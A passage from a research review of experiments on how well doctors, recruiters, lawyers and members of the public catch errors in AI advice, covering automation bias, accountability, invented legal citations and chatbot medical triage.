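Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu replied that bad information has this effect whatever its source. The doctors might have done just as badly if a senior colleague had written the flawed advice, in which case "automation bias" would be the wrong name for the problem. The trial did not test this, since all the advice came from ChatGPT.

To find out whether wrong advice misleads doctors because it comes from AI, researchers would have to give doctors identical wrong advice and tell half of them it came from an AI system and half it came from a person. If only the first half did badly, believing that the advice came from AI would be the cause. The experiment should also include doctors who receive no advice. In the Qazi trial, the control group had correct advice on all six cases, so part of the 14-point gap may be help that the other group did not get,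 rather than harm from the errors.

*Do as AI say*, a 2021 experiment, had already compared advice labelled as coming from AI with advice labelled as coming from a person. Radiologists did about 40% better with accurate advice than with inaccurate advice, and doctors in internal and emergency medicine did about 38% better. The label made no significant difference to either group's accuracy. This supports Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu.

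In breast screening, where two readers often examine each mammogram, professionals may be more willing to overrule an AI than a human colleague. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* compared second readers who followed an AI first reader with those who followed a human one. When the first reading was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if the first reader was an AI. The second readers also dismissed a few cancers that the AI had correctly flagged. Overall accuracy was still lower with the AI, at 80.8% against 85.0%, because it raised more false alarms at the threshold the researchers had chosen.

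There is no good evidence that doctors accept errors from machines more readily than from colleagues. This does little to support the rule that users remain responsible, because doctors also miss errors when a colleague misleads them. The colleague can later explain her reasoning to a regulator and take some of the blame, but ChatGPT cannot. On this evidence, the High Court's comparison of AI research with a trainee's work describes the risk fairly, but it is less fair to the person who has to answer for the error.

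### When the results contradict the machine

Doctors might catch more errors if they could see how their patients did. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) reports two experiments that tested this with 223 people who said they worked as doctors. Participants imagined treating an invented disease with an unproven drug. They saw 60 patients one at a time, half labeled as highly sensitive to the drug and half as having low sensitivity. The instructions attributed these labels to an AI system. For each patient, participants decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

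Recovery rates did not depend on a patient's label. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, 70% recovered either way, so the drug had no effect. At the end, doctors rated the drug's effectiveness for each kind of patient from 0 to 100. The correct rating was the difference between the two recovery rates, 50 in the first experiment and 0 in the second.

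| | Labelled highly sensitive | Labelled low sensitivity | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: patients given the drug | 89% | 56% | |
| Experiment 1: average rating | 69.5 | 51 | 50 |
| Experiment 2: patients given the drug | 78% | 37% | |
| Experiment 2: average rating | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

In a real clinic, the results of the first experiment would leave patients without a drug that works because of a false label, and the results of the second would have patients taking a useless drug, perhaps instead of a useful one. In the first experiment, the doctors' opinion of the AI's reliability had no detectable effect on whom they treated.

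The labels also affected the evidence the doctors saw. In the second experiment, the average doctor treated about 23 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients, of whom about 16 would have recovered. She treated about 11 of the other 30, of whom about 8 would have recovered. If she simply counted recoveries, the drug seemed to work, and to work best where the AI predicted. To see that the drug had no effect, she had to compare treated patients with untreated ones, who recovered just as often.

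The study's design makes these results less damning. The doctors knew nothing about the disease, could not examine anyone, and were not told whether the AI had been validated. Vinas and colleagues accept that participants may have been sensibly deferring to what looked like an established protocol, as their training encourages. Deference could explain whom the doctors treated, but it less easily explains why they rated a useless drug as moderately effective after observing 60 patients. The same researchers had earlier found this pattern among members of the public, who were not told that the classification came from AI. The fault may therefore lie in how people learn from any authoritative label.

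*A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) describes a study closer to ordinary practice, in which researchers gave 48 doctors an AI system that helped classify heart sounds. They then reduced its reliability in steps from 90% to 60%, 50% and finally 0%. The doctors' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. Without prompting, just one doctor in eight mentioned the decline, and a direct question from the researchers raised that share to 37.5%. Making some doctors form their own view first did not help; they scored 52% in the last stage, against 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first.

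Neely correctly concludes that the doctors did not reliably override the machine. But the machine was wrong every time in the last stage, so doctors who were right 58% of the time must have rejected its answer more often than not. Many of them corrected individual errors without recognising that the whole system had failed. The EU AI Act's oversight rules depend on people doing both.

### Which errors reviewers find

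*Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) reports on a trial in which an LLM drafted discharge documents for 58 children in a paediatric emergency department. Doctors edited 48 of the drafts. They removed 18 of the 22 statements that the model had added without support (82%), but corrected only 6 of the 22 abbreviations that it had expanded wrongly (27%).

A doctor who has just treated a child may well notice a symptom the child never had. But a wrongly expanded abbreviation reads like ordinary medical language, so to catch it she has to stop and ask what the original letters meant. The errors that reviewers missed in the trial may have been minor, since assessors found no seriously consequential discrepancies in the final records. Still, a hospital that counted edits would have concluded that its reviewers were busy and conscientious, without finding out that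 they had missed 16 abbreviations.

Reviewers without first-hand knowledge of the facts do worse. Ashoo describes a September 2026 study in which junior clinicians looking for false statements in medical information written by GPT-4o found only 15.8% of them. They did no better when the stakes were higher. The cases were simulated, and senior doctors might do better, but experience does not solve the problem.

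Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists with varying experience each read 50 mammograms and place every image in a standard category for how suspicious it looked. With each image, the radiologists saw a suggestion that they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on clinical reasoning, reports that when the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

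Competent radiologists could therefore catch these errors without the machine, whereas no doctor can recompute the breast cancer risk score. The software was also simulated and wrong unusually often, so we can't infer from the result how many errors radiologists miss in their daily work.

Radiologists have also corrected AI errors. In *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children*, they used software to look for fractures in children with a condition that makes bones brittle. At least five radiologists disagreed with the software 86 times, and they were right 76 times. Most of the software's mistakes in these cases were missed fractures. These figures don't show what share of the software's errors radiologists catch, because they leave out every error that most of the radiologists accepted.

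The best evidence of successful correction comes from intensive care. For *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues asked 228 American critical care doctors to choose treatments for difficult sepsis cases. Each option combined an amount of fluid with a dose of drugs that raise blood pressure, and five experts had rated every combination in advance. The AI advice came from a specialised system trained on hospital records, not a chatbot.

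Doctors who saw a single AI-recommended treatment made an optimal choice in 56.3% of decisions, compared with 31.8% if they had always followed the recommendation. Doctors without AI chose optimally in 47.1% of decisions, which was not significantly different from the 56.3% with AI. Doctors with AI often changed a poor recommendation by one step to reach a better combination. But bad advice still influenced them, as they chose the exact treatment the AI recommended about 19 percentage points more often than doctors working alone, with no significant difference between good and bad advice.

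These doctors had two advantages over those who looked for false statements by GPT-4o. They were specialists working in their own field, and a small change was often enough to improve a bad answer, so they didn't need to work out why the AI had chosen it. Professionals often can't correct an invented fact or a wrong diagnosis this way.

### Recruiters and bank staff

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre has run the largest of these experiments outside medicine. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany in 2023. Each made 12 choices between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed arithmetic and played a game that tested whether they would repay money.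 The professionals earned more if they picked someone who had done well.

One group decided without AI. A second received recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. A third received recommendations from a "generic" AI that used both and strongly favoured men. The researchers told the third group that relying on this system might lead them to discriminate.

The warning did not change how often professionals followed the AI's advice. They were as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair AI. Professionals working without AI somewhat favoured women. The fair AI removed this preference, while the generic AI led to discrimination against women and Italians.

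Yet the professionals often went against both systems. Even when the AI graded one applicant well above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the AI. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the problem as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to use a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. The professionals still followed the generic AI often enough to take on its prejudices, though they ignored both systems too often to benefit from their accuracy.

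The researchers had pointed the problem out to the professionals, so this was not a failure to detect an error. The professionals also had a financial reason to overlook it. They earned money by predicting performance, and the generic models were more accurate than the fair ones on the data used to build them. In follow-up interviews, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to override an AI. Real recruiters may face a similar conflict, because their employer pays them while discrimination harms the rejected applicant.

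The European Commission's EU Policy Lab concluded in *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. Even a reviewer who understands the problem will not protect applicants' rights in the way the EU AI Act intends if her employer rewards her for something else.

### Good advice that professionals reject

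A high catch rate means little by itself, because a reviewer who rejects everything would catch every error. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave some of 50 doctors access to GPT-4, while the others used only conventional resources. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. The doctors with access gained almost nothing, even though the model alone scored 16 percentage points above the doctors without it.

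More recent results are better. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors performed better with AI, whether it gave the first opinion or the second. They still did not clearly outperform the AI working alone.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology doctors from 21 countries answered questions alone, then saw a sourced answer from a system built on Llama 4 Scout, an open-weight model, and could change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

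Doctors kept their answer in 31 of the 48 cases where they were right and the AI was wrong. They accepted the AI's answer in 110 of the 171 cases where they were wrong and the AI was right. They therefore missed 61 correct answers by rejecting good advice and lost 17 by following bad advice. A regulator who worried only about automation bias would overlook most of these errors.

The bad advice did the most damage when it looked well supported. When doctors thought one of the sources backed the AI's wrong answer, they kept their own correct answer in only 8 of 23 cases, compared with 23 of 25 when they saw no such support. A conscientious reviewer should read the sources, but here doing so sometimes persuaded doctors to drop a correct answer.

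Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, reports research suggesting that a doctor who disagrees with AI may be more likely to lose a malpractice suit. This may soon give professionals another reason to go along with AI.

### What changes as systems improve

Much of this evidence concerns models that developers have since replaced. The newest model named in these experiments on professionals is ChatGPT-5.1, from late 2025. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) used it in a follow-up trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. All 72 doctors had AI training and received advice with deliberate errors in three of six cases. Half also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard tests and a traffic-light rating of its advice on each case, calculated from the ratings of three other models. This group scored 7.6 percentage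 points higher than the other half.

Doctors evidently do better when they are told where to look. The trial does not show whether they had become better at catching errors since 2025, because no participant received error-free advice. Using a newer model also doesn't make much difference when researchers insert the errors themselves. The important questions are how often a 2026 model makes errors on its own, and whether the errors it still makes are harder to notice.

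Suppose an older system makes errors in 10% of its outputs and reviewers catch 60% of them, so 4% of outputs are wrong and get through. A better system makes errors in 1% of its outputs and reviewers catch only 20% of them, so 0.8% get through. If the errors are equally harmful, total harm falls by four-fifths, but reviewers miss 80% of the errors instead of 40%.

There are two reasons to expect the catch rate to fall. Someone who has seen 99 good outputs in a row may stop looking carefully. The early run of correct suggestions in the mammogram experiment probably encouraged radiologists to do this. The remaining errors may also be harder to catch. When Sivaraman and colleagues tested their system on the records of 6,928 patients, its recommendations were better overall than the treating doctors' decisions, but this advantage disappeared in several kinds of complex case, many of which doctors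 also find difficult.

*Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) argues that a second reader improves safety only if she does not fail on the same cases for the same reasons. A doctor who is right 80% of the time would catch most of a system's errors if they were spread randomly across cases. But if a better system fails only on cases that doctors also get wrong, she may catch hardly any of its errors, however hard she tries.

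No experiment described here has measured how the catch rate changes as a system's error rate falls from 10% to 1%, so the drop in catch rate from 60% to 20% is a guess. But *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study* shows large gains alongside weak error-catching. AI raised readers' ability to tell normal from abnormal images from 68.9% to 90.0%, on a scale where guessing scores 50%, but when the AI missed an abnormality, the readers followed it 70% of the time.

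Reviewers also change outputs that were right. Suppose they wrongly alter 1% of the correct outputs of each system. For 1,000 outputs, the results are:

| | Older system | Better system |
|---|---|---|
| Errors before review | 100 | 10 |
| Errors that reviewers catch | 60 | 2 |
| Errors that get through | 40 | 8 |
| Correct outputs that reviewers spoil | 9 | 10 |
| Wrong outputs after review | 49 | 18 |

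Reviewing every output halves the number of wrong outputs with the older system but raises it from 10 to 18 with the better one, so patients would be safer if the better system's outputs were not all reviewed. Review would help there only if reviewers introduced errors into fewer than about one in 500 correct outputs, or caught many more of the remaining errors. At five minutes an output, finding one error takes about an hour and a half with the older system and more than 40 hours with the better one.

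The rule doesn't account for this change. The Federation of State Medical Boards, as quoted by Ashoo, says the doctor "should be held accountable for any harms that occur". With the better system, she has to answer for 8 of the machine's errors instead of 40. But she was much less likely to catch each one, and a patient's lawyer will see only the error she missed.

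## Whether being held responsible makes people check better

Being held responsible makes people check automated systems more carefully, but only in some conditions. Psychologists began testing this on cockpit automation in the 1990s. It matters for the experiments on doctors and recruiters because the participants risked little or nothing by missing an error. Defenders of user responsibility can argue that a doctor who could lose her licence will look harder than a volunteer who will never meet the patient.

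### Accountability in the cockpit

*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students flew a simulated plane through 100 events, such as a gauge entering its danger zone. Half had a computer aid that announced events and gave instructions for handling them. The aid failed to announce six events and gave wrong instructions on six others. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges were always right.

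Students with the aid missed an average of 2.4 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.2 for students without it. They also followed 3.9 of the six wrong instructions. They still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 events, while students without the aid responded correctly to 84.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Accountability and Automation Bias*, used a similar task to test whether accountability would reduce these errors. Students made fewer errors when they expected to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions, but not when they had to justify how quickly they responded or how well they tracked a moving target. This is the founding result in the field and still the best experimental support for the rule. But the students could catch the aid's mistakes by glancing at a gauge that was never wrong, and few people who use AI have such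 an easy and reliable check.

Professionals reacted differently. In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested airline pilots in simulated flights and found that holding them accountable made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more and made fewer errors, but the researchers found this pattern only afterwards, and it may just mean that careful pilots also feel responsible. Pilots already answer to an airline and a licensing authority, so an experimenter's demand may have added little. A new clause in a code of conduct may add equally little for doctors and lawyers, who had to answer for their work before AI.

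Later experiments are few and small. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets in simulated combat with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the worse aid made more errors, but accountability removed the difference. In *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing*, León, Chiou and Wilkins had 40 people manage resources alongside an AI agent and told half of them to expect to justify their strategy. The accountable half shared more, but sharing resources is different from catching errors. In a thesis, Wilkins finds surprisingly little research on accountability and automation, and doubts whether the older findings apply to current technology.

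*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) provides indirect evidence. It counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. When experts worked on tasks from their own field, the bias was much weaker or absent. The survey suggests that many participants in the earlier studies had no incentive to check. That may be right, but experts also know more than online workers, so the comparison cannot separate motive from ability. Expertise does not always remove the bias either, since the AI-trained doctors in the trial by Qazi and colleagues still showed it.

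### Paying for mistakes

Money is a crude substitute for a regulator, but experimenters can vary it. Haduong and Smith (2024), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, recruited 302 online workers to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. For each of 24 reviews, participants answered alone, saw an AI's verdict and then confirmed or changed their answer. The reviews came in three sets of eight:

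- In the baseline set, participants earned 50 cents for each correct answer.
- In the payment set, they also lost 80 cents for each wrong answer.
- In the timed set, they earned the 50 cents only if they answered correctly within 30 seconds.

The threat of losing money made people take 40% longer over their first answer and 10% longer to consider the AI's advice, but their accuracy hardly changed. Some became slightly more likely to abandon a correct answer when the AI disagreed, although this did not happen in a group that saw the words behind the AI's verdict highlighted.

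The threat probably had so little effect because people are very bad at recognising fake reviews. In earlier tests they had recognised them 55% of the time, barely better than chance. Haduong and Smith also chose reviews on which the AI was right exactly half the time, so following it was no better than guessing. Participants had a good reason to find the AI's errors but no reliable way to do so. A doctor with an opaque risk score is in much the same position. Losing a licence is a far larger penalty than losing 80 cents, and Haduong and Smith expect experts to behave differently from online workers, but a larger threat would not have made participants better at recognising fake reviews.

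### The price of a check

Incentives have more effect when people can check the AI's answer. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) reports five experiments in which a total of 731 people looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. The researchers treat over-reliance as a choice. A person can solve the maze herself, check the AI's answer or accept it unchecked, and she weighs the effort of each option against what she gains by being right.

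Previous studies had mostly found that explanations do not stop people from accepting an AI's wrong answers. Vasconcelos and colleagues think this is because checking the explanation usually took about as much effort as doing the task. For example, someone checking an answer about a passage of text may have to read the passage anyway.

The researchers used mazes to change that balance. In an easy maze, people accepted wrong answers about as often with an explanation as without one. In harder mazes, explanations reduced over-reliance, since finding a route from scratch took far more effort than checking one. Explanations that were easier to follow reduced it further, as did higher pay for correct answers in the fourth experiment. Higher pay therefore improved checking in the mazes, where participants could find the error by looking, but not with the hotel reviews.

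The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a similar effect in a randomised experiment with 2,784 people who labelled data with AI help. Participants were less likely to correct the AI's mistakes when correcting them took extra effort. Those who thought well of AI also corrected fewer mistakes.

For a legal research tool, this suggests linking each claim to the paragraph of the judgment that supports it, so that the lawyer can compare the two in seconds. A fluent page of reasoning would take much longer to check. But sources do not guarantee a good check. In the trial by Chanda and colleagues, doctors who had the correct answer usually gave it up when they thought a source supported the AI's wrong answer.

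The same reasoning gives a rough idea of how large a penalty has to be. Suppose a check costs a professional £10 of her time. If the system errs in 10% of its outputs and she catches 60% of the errors, each check has a 6% chance of finding one, so checking is worthwhile for her only if a missed error would cost her more than about £167. If the system errs in 1% of its outputs and she catches 20% of the errors, the chance falls to 0.2% and the threshold rises to £5,000. Both thresholds rise tenfold if only one missed error in ten is discovered. If she cannot catch any of the errors, no penalty makes checking worthwhile.

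Professionals also check because of conscience or habit, so this arithmetic overstates how much their checking depends on penalties. But it does explain why people under the same rule may check a poor tool carefully and barely check a good one.

### Answering first and answering fast

Software can also make people think before they see the AI's advice, for example by requiring them to commit to an answer first. Buçinca and colleagues tested such measures, known as cognitive forcing functions, in 2021. According to a summary by Vasconcelos and colleagues, people followed the AI's advice less often, whether it was wrong or right. Participants did best with the designs they liked and trusted least, which gives developers a commercial reason to leave those designs out.

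Raees and Papangelis found that forcing functions were among the few measures that helped people rely on AI appropriately. Most kinds of explanation had no effect, and people relied on AI less appropriately when tasks were harder. However, 20 of the 22 studies they reviewed used lay people, and the evidence for professionals is weaker. In the heart-sound experiment, doctors who formed their own view first did no better than the other doctors once the AI had failed completely.

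Time pressure weakens checking more consistently. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024) asked people to prescribe medicines to imaginary aliens by following rules on the screen. Participants could see everything they needed to check the AI's recommendations. In the second of two experiments, with 316 people, a timer increased over-reliance on the AI when its recommendation appeared before participants had answered.

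In the first experiment, with 159 people, participants who had worked under a timer behaved much the same after the researchers removed it. If that also happens at work, giving staff more time may not immediately change habits they formed under time pressure. But the session lasted only 20 minutes, so this is weak evidence at best.

Swaroop and colleagues could also use people's behavior in the first half of a session to predict who would over-rely on the AI in the second half. People who did not over-rely were more accurate with the AI than they or the AI would have been alone. The others did not reach that level, and the researchers suggest slowing them down by showing the AI's advice only after they have answered. An employer could do this for staff who are likely to over-rely, instead of giving everyone the same warning.

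The timed reviews in Haduong and Smith's experiment support the same conclusion. Participants had 30 seconds, about as long as they took without a limit, but they rushed, finished in 20, and were slightly less accurate. One participant said they "just went with" the AI's decision in the timed reviews.

### Lawyers and invented citations

Lawyers' use of AI is the closest thing to a field test of the rule. Lawyers answer to courts and regulators, they can check a citation in about a minute, and judges have punished them for citing invented cases since *Mata v. Avianca* in June 2023. A public database of court decisions about material that AI made up, kept by Damien Charlotin, a researcher who teaches at HEC Paris, held 2,334 cases in late November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*).

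The number of these decisions has grown steeply. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported a total of 712 at the end of December 2025. About 90% were written that year, which leaves about 70 from 2023 and 2024. By 8 May 2026, Charlotin had identified 1,398.

It is tempting to conclude that sanctions do not work. But the count depends on how many people use AI and how many errors courts notice, as well as on how careful people are. An invented example shows how far these can diverge:

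| | Earlier year | Later year |
|---|---|---|
| Filings prepared with AI | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Filings with an invented citation | 200 (2%) | 1,000 (1%) |
| Share of those that courts catch | 10% | 30% |
| Decisions in the database | 20 | 300 |

Users in the later year are twice as careful, yet the database grows fifteen times as fast.

AI use has certainly risen. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. Detection has improved too, at least in the database. The latest total includes 1,390 cases from 2026 and 944 from earlier years. The database held only 712 cases at the end of 2025, so Charlotin must have found more than 200 older ones since.

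Most of the cases in the total involve litigants without lawyers, whom professional discipline cannot reach. In February 2026, the US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit (2026) cited the database's figure of 239 cases involving American lawyers and complained that the problem "shows no sign of abating" despite news stories, training and judges' warnings. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) classifies 18 of its 100 confirmed or suspected incidents as involving lawyers or their firms. Lee warns that such figures do not show how often different groups make errors.

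Charlotin's count of cases has fallen during 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth by late November. Part of the fall may disappear as he finds more decisions from these months, as he did for 2025. He attributes the fall mostly to better AI models and tools. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) reports that invented citations did not become consistently rarer across eight generations of ChatGPT models, and that GPT-5.1 produced them more often than the best version from mid-2024. This casts some doubt on his explanation, but GPT-5.1 dates from late 2025 and lawyers have had better models since. If Charlotin is right, sanctions contributed little to the fall, just as they were not the only cause of the earlier rise.

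Many of the first lawyers whom courts sanctioned said they had not known that AI could invent cases, according to *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026). News of a sanction is useful information for such lawyers, even if the fine is small. In *AI Hallucination Cases*, Willison (2025) recalls hoping in 2023 that the *Mata* story would keep other lawyers from making the same mistake, but he later called that hope naive.

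Ignorance does not explain every case. The New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage* describes a lawyer whose appeal papers contained 23 fake citations. The lawyer cited many of them after learning of the problem, and argued at the hearing that 90% of the citations were accurate. The court imposed a $5,000 sanction for the invented material. *Commit or Abstain?* reports that in October 2026 a federal court reviewed filings whose author admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them. That lapse is easier to understand, because lawyers have long trusted Westlaw as a database of real cases.

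*Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) says courts have raised penalties because lighter ones did not deter people, and criticises sanctions as uneven. Charlotin's entries from late April and early May 2026 also show this unevenness, with some lawyers receiving only a warning and others penalties of $1,000 to $17,200. Social Science Space's *A status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026) calls the sanctions relatively moderate so far and notes that the cases are a tiny share of all litigation.

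A better test would count errors in a large sample of court filings, including errors no judge had noticed, and compare courts that punish heavily with courts that do not. Researchers have already done such a count for scientific papers. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) audits 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimates that there were 146,932 invented references in 2025 alone. Scientists put their names to their references and can look them up as easily as lawyers can. That responsibility did not lead all of them to check, although the audit cannot show how many more errors there would have been without it.

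### Checking to avoid blame

Accountability can also lead professionals to protect themselves at the expense of a patient or client. The simplest way to avoid blame for an AI's error is to ignore the AI. If a doctor follows wrong advice, the record shows it, but a patient harmed because the doctor rejected correct advice may never find out. Haduong and Smith cite a 2023 survey by Gazit, Arazy and Hertz in which responsibility led business managers to rely on AI less appropriately, though the managers only reported what they would do and were not observed. The doctors in Chanda's trial already lost more correct answers by rejecting good advice than by following bad advice, so making them warier could have done patients more harm than good.

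Fear of blame can also lead people to follow the AI's advice. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla note in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions* that accountability often makes people try harder and decide better, but that people sometimes decide worse when they try to anticipate what a third party wants. A doctor who expects a jury to blame her for overriding the AI has a reason to follow advice she thinks is wrong.

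Others will sign off mechanically. *Commit or Abstain?* describes a State Bar of California proposal to require lawyers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are accurate. Texas has proposed requiring anyone who signs a filing to vouch that its citations, quotations and holdings are not fabricated. Like the version of accountability that worked in the flight simulator, both proposals concern accuracy and name something a lawyer can check. But lawyers may confirm that each case exists and stop there. The federal appeals court for the western United States anticipated this when it wrote, in an order quoted in Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*, that a competent lawyer "must also read and reason". Hicks warns of AI-written arguments that quietly hurt the client. A court has much less reason to notice those than a case that does not exist, so they could become more common even as invented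 citations decline.

Accountability is therefore most likely to improve checking when a professional knows in advance that she will have to justify her accuracy, can find the errors by looking, and has time to look. Her employer often controls how much time she has. A clinic that disciplines doctors for missed errors and also ranks them by patients seen per hour makes them accountable for both accuracy and speed, and accountability for speed did not reduce errors in the simulator. A regulator investigating a missed error should ask how long the clinic allowed for each review. It should also ask for cases in which staff rejected correct advice, because a clinic that records only the bad advice staff accepted gives them a reason to reject too much.

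## Whether the public, children and people in distress can scrutinise AI advice

Members of the public have a reason to check a chatbot's advice, but they may lack the ability. Most have no training in the subject, and many have nobody to ask. Researchers have tested how well people handle such advice, mostly with medical questions and mostly with adults who were not in distress.

### Ten medical scenarios

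*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment with 1,298 UK adults. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. They agreed on the right response to each, on a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions each scenario might involve.

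Participants read a scenario as if the symptoms were their own, chose a response and named the conditions they had considered. The researchers gave three groups a chatbot (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) and told a control group to use whatever they normally would at home, which for most people meant a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's.

When the researchers gave the full scenarios directly to the models, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high as those of people using the models. Chatbots made no significant difference to people's choice of response. Across all four groups, participants chose correctly only 43% of the time, and they tended to underestimate how urgent the problem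 was.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions one in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant's final answer includes one | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone chooses the right response | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant chooses the right response | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

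The first problem was that people often left out information the chatbot needed. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that 16 began with only part of the necessary information. In 7 of those 16, the participant mentioned more symptoms later. A doctor would have asked about the missing symptoms, because patients often don't know which ones matter. The models could also give inconsistent advice. Two participants described the symptoms of a brain bleed in very similar words, and the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

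The second loss came from how people used the answers. The models suggested a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds of conversations, but participants left at least half of those suggestions out of their final answers. On average, a chatbot suggested 2.21 conditions, of which 34.0% were correct, and participants listed 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct. Picking at random from the chatbot's suggestions would have been correct about 34% of the time, so participants' own judgement added very little.

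This study is close to a direct test of what a user-responsibility rule requires of the public, and most participants failed it. A few did scrutinise the chatbot. One held back some information and later used it to test the chatbot's suggestions, and others steered the conversation away from a mistake. At least one participant relied on the chatbot's tone instead, explaining that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

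The scoring may overstate how well the models did. The researchers did not deduct marks for wrong conditions, so a longer list had a better chance of including a right one. But that does not explain why people with chatbots did worse than the control group, since the researchers marked both the same way. The participants were also not ill, and were paid £2.25 for taking part. Someone with real chest pain would care more about the answer, though she might also think less clearly.

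Two common ways of testing a model would have missed the problem. The models mostly passed medical exam questions on the same conditions, but in several cases a model scored above 80% on those questions while people using it scored below 20%. Bean and colleagues also had a language model play the patient, and these simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did. A developer with a duty to test its chatbot would therefore need to test it with real people.

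### Newer models

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and developers have since replaced all three models. The researchers expect newer models to score higher on medical tests but are unsure whether people using them will do better. One member of the team writes in Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won’t make you better at diagnosing yourself* that studies of newer versions suggest the same problems remain.

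OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health for consumers in January 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* reports on the system's 960 responses to 60 cases written by clinicians. The system recognised classic emergencies such as stroke, but it underestimated the urgency of 52% of emergencies overall. For example, it advised people with a life-threatening complication of diabetes to see someone within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to an emergency department. In borderline cases, its advice also shifted, usually towards less urgent care, when the patient mentioned that family or friends thought the symptoms were minor. People often mention such things when they describe an illness, and few would guess that doing so could change the advice.

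*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compared GPT-5.5 with two other models on questions about breathing problems. GPT-5.5 did best. All three answered many questions accurately and safely but underestimated the urgency of some cases, particularly serious ones.

Neither test involved human users. In both, the model itself gave the wrong advice, so a user would have needed to know better than the model. The main fault in Bean's experiment was different, because there the chatbot often mentioned the right condition and the user passed over it. Better models should give wrong advice less often. They could also reduce the loss of information by asking more questions. In *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models*, a study of answers about children's hip X-rays, Gemini 1.5 Pro asked for more details in nearly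 98% of its responses, compared with about 61% for GPT-4o and Claude.

### Telling good advice from bad

Two studies asked lay people to judge medical answers directly, and their results differ on how badly people do. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) used GPT-3, a now very old model, to answer questions that patients had sent to doctors online. Four doctors sorted the AI answers into high and low accuracy. Participants who did not know where the answers came from judged 95% of the accurate AI answers valid, 87% of the inaccurate ones and 81% of the real doctors' answers. They were about equally willing to follow all three.

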